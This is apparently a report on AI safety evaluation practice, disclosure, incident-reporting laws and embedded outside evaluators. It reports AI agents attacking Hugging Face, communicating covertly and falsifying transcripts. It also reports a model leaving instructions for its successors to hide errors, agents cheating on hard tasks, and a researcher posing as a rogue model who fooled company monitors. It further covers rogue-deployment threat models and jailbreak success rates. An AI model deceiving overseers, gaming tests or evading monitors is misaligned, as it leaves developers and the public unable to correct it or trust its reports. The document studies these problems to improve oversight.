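Stein-Perlman also suspects that developers substantially underestimate their models because of poor elicitation. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one Claude model and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that he picked his examples, so they do not show how common the problem is.

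OpenAI may have been right that o3 was below its threshold, even though its report gave no argument for that conclusion. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used models from the same year and found no significant benefit for novices trying to complete the core tasks. But readers of OpenAI's report had to trust the company, because they could not have reached its conclusion from the published scores.

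The other large gap is between companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers each disclosed about testing one of their leading models.

| Tests disclosed for | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical risk | Yes | Yes, without details | Yes | No |
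| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated AI research | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scheming and misalignment | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A "no" means the developer disclosed nothing, though it may still have tested the model. Either way, the developer has given no warning, and this matters more when it publishes the model's weights, as DeepSeek and Z.ai did here, because such a release is hard to reverse. A "yes" doesn't guarantee a good report. The institute credits Google with giving human comparisons for its biology tests, but Reed and colleagues found none in the same model's report.

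### Whether readers can recognise a warning in 2026

System cards have since become longer and more informative about how models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the GPT-6.2 cards cover tests of whether agents get around restrictions, attack systems outside their task, mislead users or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI's agents had done several of these things when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

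System cards had already described some of the behaviour behind the summer's break-ins. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company says it had described both in earlier cards. However, readers can learn little from such descriptions about how likely a tendency is to cause harm, or whether the developer considers it serious enough to change its plans.

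David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned in October 2026. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it hurried from one launch to the next. OpenAI replied that it was working with more external evaluators and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi argues that the card for GPT-6 Astra contains a loud warning for readers who can recognise it.

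Such readers exist, and they sometimes notice what others miss. But an official at a hospital regulator is unlikely to have the time or background to find a warning spread across a long technical document. Anthropic's biology reporting, by contrast, gives many scores and expert ratings, but it gives no result that would lead the company to declare CB-2 crossed.

### Anthropic's advice on safety tests

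On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, which recommends how to design, run and report these evaluations. The company warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The paper defines safety evaluations as tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, so they differ from the capability tests that STREAM covers.

Developers often count how many harmful requests a model refuses, but a model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score while failing to help people in a crisis. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

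Many tests also consist of a single message, while people often extract harmful information gradually. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to each message, independently of the others. The failure rate would be 2% in a single-message test, but about 10% of five-message conversations would contain a harmful answer. Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, and counts the whole conversation as a failure if any answer is inappropriate.

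AI models also grade many of these tests. These graders can miss harmful content or give higher scores to longer answers and to models from the same company. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to check AI graders against human experts, publish the statistical uncertainty, and document their test settings so that others can repeat the tests. These recommendations are similar to STREAM's requirements, which suggests that at least one large developer now finds such requirements practical.

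These recommendations would make scores more trustworthy, but readers could not tell from them alone which score should delay a release. Anthropic's competitors are also free to ignore the recommendations.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

A reader might look for that missing rule in the developer's safety framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, quoting the relevant passage and giving a reason for each score. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

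They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among its competitors on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
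| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds and deciding how much risk is acceptable. Risk analysis determines when a test result becomes a warning, and it is the area where companies have the fewest good examples to copy. No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

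The totals depend on how Stelling and colleagues weighted the criteria, and they compare a young industry with aviation and nuclear power. They also measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. But outsiders can only hold a company to what it has written. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments became weaker from one version to the next without a clear explanation. Unless a company publishes its reasons, readers cannot tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. The biology alert that disappeared after Google revised its definitions is an example.

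### Legal duties

Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of rules that now give some of these documents legal backing. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges it to give its framework to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to cover internal deployment in them. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold at which California treats a developer as large, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

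New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Legislators amended it to largely follow California's approach, but with a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The table lists the main rules on incidents in the three jurisdictions.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of frontier models |
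| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours to an authority such as the police if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

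These deadlines apply to incidents, which the laws define mostly by harm that has already occurred. A test result that crosses a developer's capability threshold is not an incident. The public normally learns of it from the report that California requires by the time a developer releases a new frontier model. In the EU, signatories of the Code must send the AI Office a report on the model when they put it on the market. Both rules make an existing practice mandatory, but neither requires developers to notify the public before release.

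Internal deployment is the main exception. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Officials can therefore learn about a model that the company never releases. Three months is still a long wait at the current pace of AI progress. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% between summaries.

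The EU's duties under the Act apply mainly to models that a company has placed on the market. They often don't cover a model that a developer uses only for its own internal processes. This means they may not cover systems like the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### The rules applied to the Hugging Face attack

Whether the attack on Hugging Face was reportable depends on legal definitions. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage seems to have been far below the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The attack could still be reportable under SB 53 if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to elicit it.

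OpenAI's agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. ExploitGym was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise reporting the attack. Another could argue that the agents were trying to understand a grader and that the catastrophic risk had not materially increased.

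The EU's Code fits the case better, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting incidents involving serious cybersecurity breaches. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also played a smaller part in the attack, so OpenAI could not simply reply that only an unreleased model was responsible.

The next table shows when a report would have been due under each rule if that rule had covered the events. New York's law was not yet in force, so its dates are hypothetical. The July 5 column applies only if the law would have treated the agents' takeover of a service inside OpenAI as an incident.

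| Rule | If the clock started on July 5, when OpenAI found the takeover | If it started on July 20, when OpenAI found its role in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | July 8 | July 23 |
| EU Code, five days | July 10 | July 25 |
| California, 15 days | July 20 | August 4 |

The attack began on July 11. A report about the takeover could have reached officials before then under the two shorter deadlines, but not under California's. Officials would have had only one to three days to understand the report and intervene. However, the three laws probably would not have required a report, because the takeover affected only OpenAI's own systems.

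OpenAI publicly announced the attack on July 21, before every reporting deadline. The slow part was discovering whose agents were responsible, and the laws do little about that because their deadlines run only from when the developer finds out. Anthropic likewise found its models' break-ins only when it searched old records, months after the earliest one. Requiring developers to check test records regularly would have shortened the delay in discovery more than a tighter reporting deadline.

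California's rules would probably not have covered Anthropic's cases, since the company blamed a configuration error and no one reported an injury. Anthropic says that in another incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute published an account on August 4. When an incident happens in an outside test like this, laws that require developers to report it depend on the tester telling the developer.

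### Confidentiality and disclosure

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed biology question could help an attacker, and a published test may end up in the training data of later models, which would score well without having the skill it measures. Elicitation methods can also be commercially valuable, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's assessment.

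Confidential reports may also be more candid, because a company may hesitate to tell officials about an ambiguous incident if the report will appear in the press the next day. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is to publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027.

The case for disclosure rests partly on the fact that companies in other industries have hidden problems. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it, and Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests. Disclosure also lets outside experts correct honest mistakes, as the test's makers did when they re-ran o3 in the harder format. Public reports reach people whom a regulator might not think to tell, as when OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic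 to search its own records.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would then state publicly whether the details support the developer's claim. The value of that statement depends on how much the body can see and how freely it can speak. SB 53 is weaker. It lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

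Few of these reasons justify withholding the result that would change a developer's mind. Knowing that a company would reconsider its verdict at a score of 60% doesn't teach an attacker how to make a pathogen. Developers may fear committing to a number that later looks wrong, and Reed and colleagues accept that developers often need to weigh several kinds of evidence together. They therefore ask only that developers publish an indicative set of results in advance and be free to reinterpret it as new information comes in.

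## Outside evaluators: access, time and money

An independent body can vouch for a developer's private evidence only if it can see that evidence, has time to study it and may publish its findings. Few organisations do this work for frontier models. The best known, including METR and Apollo Research, are small research groups. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test some of the same models, and commercial firms such as Irregular and EquiStamp run or build tests for AI companies.

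### Testing by permission

METR lists 22 of its assessments on its website, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The companies cooperated in 19 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator who wants to study a closed model before its release, or one that a company uses only internally, needs the company's permission. The US government's process for early access, which Google joined for Gemini 4 Argon, is also voluntary.

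An evaluator's contract with a developer can also limit what the evaluator publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that some contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, it can keep the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion out of the report.

METR has often had better terms than that. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published its assessment 29 days after the date of the version it reviewed. Two months later, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's section on automated research, and Anthropic prepared changes in response. METR published its original and updated reviews together, with an account of the differences. Readers still had to take part of Anthropic's argument on trust, because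 it relied on internal tests and staff surveys that Anthropic had not published in full. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on its use kept them from running large tests before the deadline. Bigger tests also needed more computing power, which was becoming more expensive.

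METR's 228 tasks show how much these limits could matter. METR runs a model about eight times on each task, or 1,824 runs in all. If a run takes six hours on average and the cap allows 20 at once, the full set would take about 23 days. In five days, the testers could finish 400 runs, enough to try every task only once. They would also have no time to improve their prompts and tools after seeing the model fail. A short testing period is therefore more likely to lead testers to miss a risk than to raise a false alarm.

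Lawrence Chan, who had left METR by then, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may get less time with the next model, or none. METR has still criticised Anthropic, which let METR's staff work inside the company a few months after the critical review. But METR is well known, so its experience is a poor guide to what a new evaluator could risk publishing.

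### Testing before a model is finished

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model's final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't examine if they have only the finished model. Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

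Testers who can sample several checkpoints can see when a behaviour appears and how fast it spreads. If they can also read the training records, they can check whether training rewarded it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Someone testing only the finished model might catch it hiding an error, but would not learn when the behaviour began or what had encouraged it.

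Earlier testing costs more, since testing five checkpoints takes five times as many runs as testing one. Testing earlier also can't make a test safe. Chan accepted that earlier tests, tighter isolation and better monitoring would all help, but pointed out that it is hard for people to contain something much smarter than they are.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes different precautions for each stage of a model's life. The company says it contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when it deploys them internally, and adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment when it releases them to the public. This partly closes the gap in protection during development that mattered in July. But the company runs these checks itself, and before the July attack different teams held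 different parts of the warning. An outsider with access to all the parts might have connected them.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried assessing whole companies rather than single models in its first Frontier Risk Report, published on May 19, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used the models.

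METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents were able to start one, whether they would try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

METR tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were significantly worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

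METR judged whether agents would try mainly from real incidents, some of which companies had reported to it privately. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to conceal. Giving little weight to artificial tests of behaviour avoided some of the problems with evaluation awareness. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary, reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

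The work on safeguards depended most on access. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a rogue model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes, which correspond to a model's chain of thought. METR therefore thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. This conclusion holds only if models have to write down their reasoning on hard tasks. METR could establish that they had to because the companies shared private details of how they had built the models.

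METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face 53 days later. The attack differed from the danger METR had described, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. But hundreds of them worked together towards a goal nobody had given them, and OpenAI shut the models down within days of discovering its role. METR's report was a better warning of this than the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was very general. Its main findings cover four companies together, so a reader could not learn from them that one company was running cyber tests without its monitors.

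The assessment was also slow. According to URIBurner, it covers February 16 to March 16, and METR published it 64 days later. If capability doubles every four months, it grew by about 44% in that time. METR hopes to repeat such assessments periodically, which would at least cover models that companies never release.

Widening an evaluation's scope makes it less precise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from one model to a system, and then to many agents, adds sources of variation to the results. "It's a mess," she said. METR's verdict on four companies is harder to reproduce than a benchmark score, but it addresses a more important question.

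### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon made a similar promise. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued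 that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are better evidence of what inside access can achieve, because METR learned enough to contradict the impression the company's public report gave.

The right to publish was in dispute throughout the autumn. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones.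 A new evaluator therefore can't demonstrate its independence until Anthropic trusts it, which makes it harder for the field to grow.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16. They are METR, Apollo, Transluce (a research lab that evaluates AI models) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) report different parts of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes others.

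| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; interviews with staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access, which is narrower than it proposed |
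| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's terms are the best documented. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it. Apollo will see training data, checkpoints and flagged behaviour, but only for agreed models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

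A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says the monitors were off for a week, and the records for that week are outside Apollo's agreed scope. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not that an engineer had said the monitors were off for a week.

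Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI missed signs before the July attack, which supports her point. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

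Employees may also be reluctant to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make its staff more guarded with evaluators.

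OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is standard practice for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. It makes less sense for findings about a model's capabilities, because the people who need to prepare for those capabilities would hear about them later.

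Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of what Altman had promised. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

The most valuable term may be Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Apollo has already used this right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026). Nightingale's researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Apollo later reports that it found no subversion, readers will know that the result may be weak evidence.

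### Staff, time and money

The available figures show how small these teams are.

| Assessment | Staff | Time spent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | 3 people | 6 days on site | 44 days after the attack ended |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time equivalents | 11 weeks | 7 days after the work ended |
| Apollo on alignment at OpenAI | 6 people | 4 months | Two reports planned |

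For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI at first gave the researchers only two days on site and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones. If all six people on Apollo's team work full time, its four-month pilot will take 24 person-months, almost four times as much staff time as METR's stay at Anthropic. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, customers could be using a newer model before a four-month assessment of the current one ends.

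METR seems to have shifted effort toward larger projects. Its website lists nine reports on particular models' capabilities in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026, while its broader risk assessments rose from two to five. The list leaves out some shorter measurements, so METR may have tested more models than it shows. But METR has not been able to study every new model as closely as it studies a few.

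METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. In late 2025, METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That is at least $200 million a year for each company, about 13 times METR's estimate for 2026, though only part of it will pay for evaluation. An evaluator that takes developers' money can therefore grow much faster than one that refuses it.

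More money would not remove every limit. The companies have discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also spread a small group of experts more thinly. METR's staff helped write AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, but so far each assessor has had to negotiate its own terms.

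A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that it would refuse to give an evaluator. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But a lawsuit usually follows the harm, and it can take years.

### Tests that need no permission

Once a model is public, outsiders can test it without a special agreement. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. By early December 2026, the tracker had results for 78 model releases on 17 benchmarks. The releases included GPT-6.2 Astra, which had come out on November 17. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private.

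The tracker makes companies easier to compare than their system cards do. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. Attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and about a 95% chance against Neon. Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is related to the behavior behind the attack on Hugging Face. Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Neon in 8% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

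Gray Swan is not fully independent of the companies it tests, since it credits Meta on the cheating benchmark. Its main benchmarks also measure safeguards and behaviour rather than what a model could do without its safeguards. A public tracker like this can warn customers within weeks of a release, but it can't detect a problem in a model that a company is still training or using only internally.
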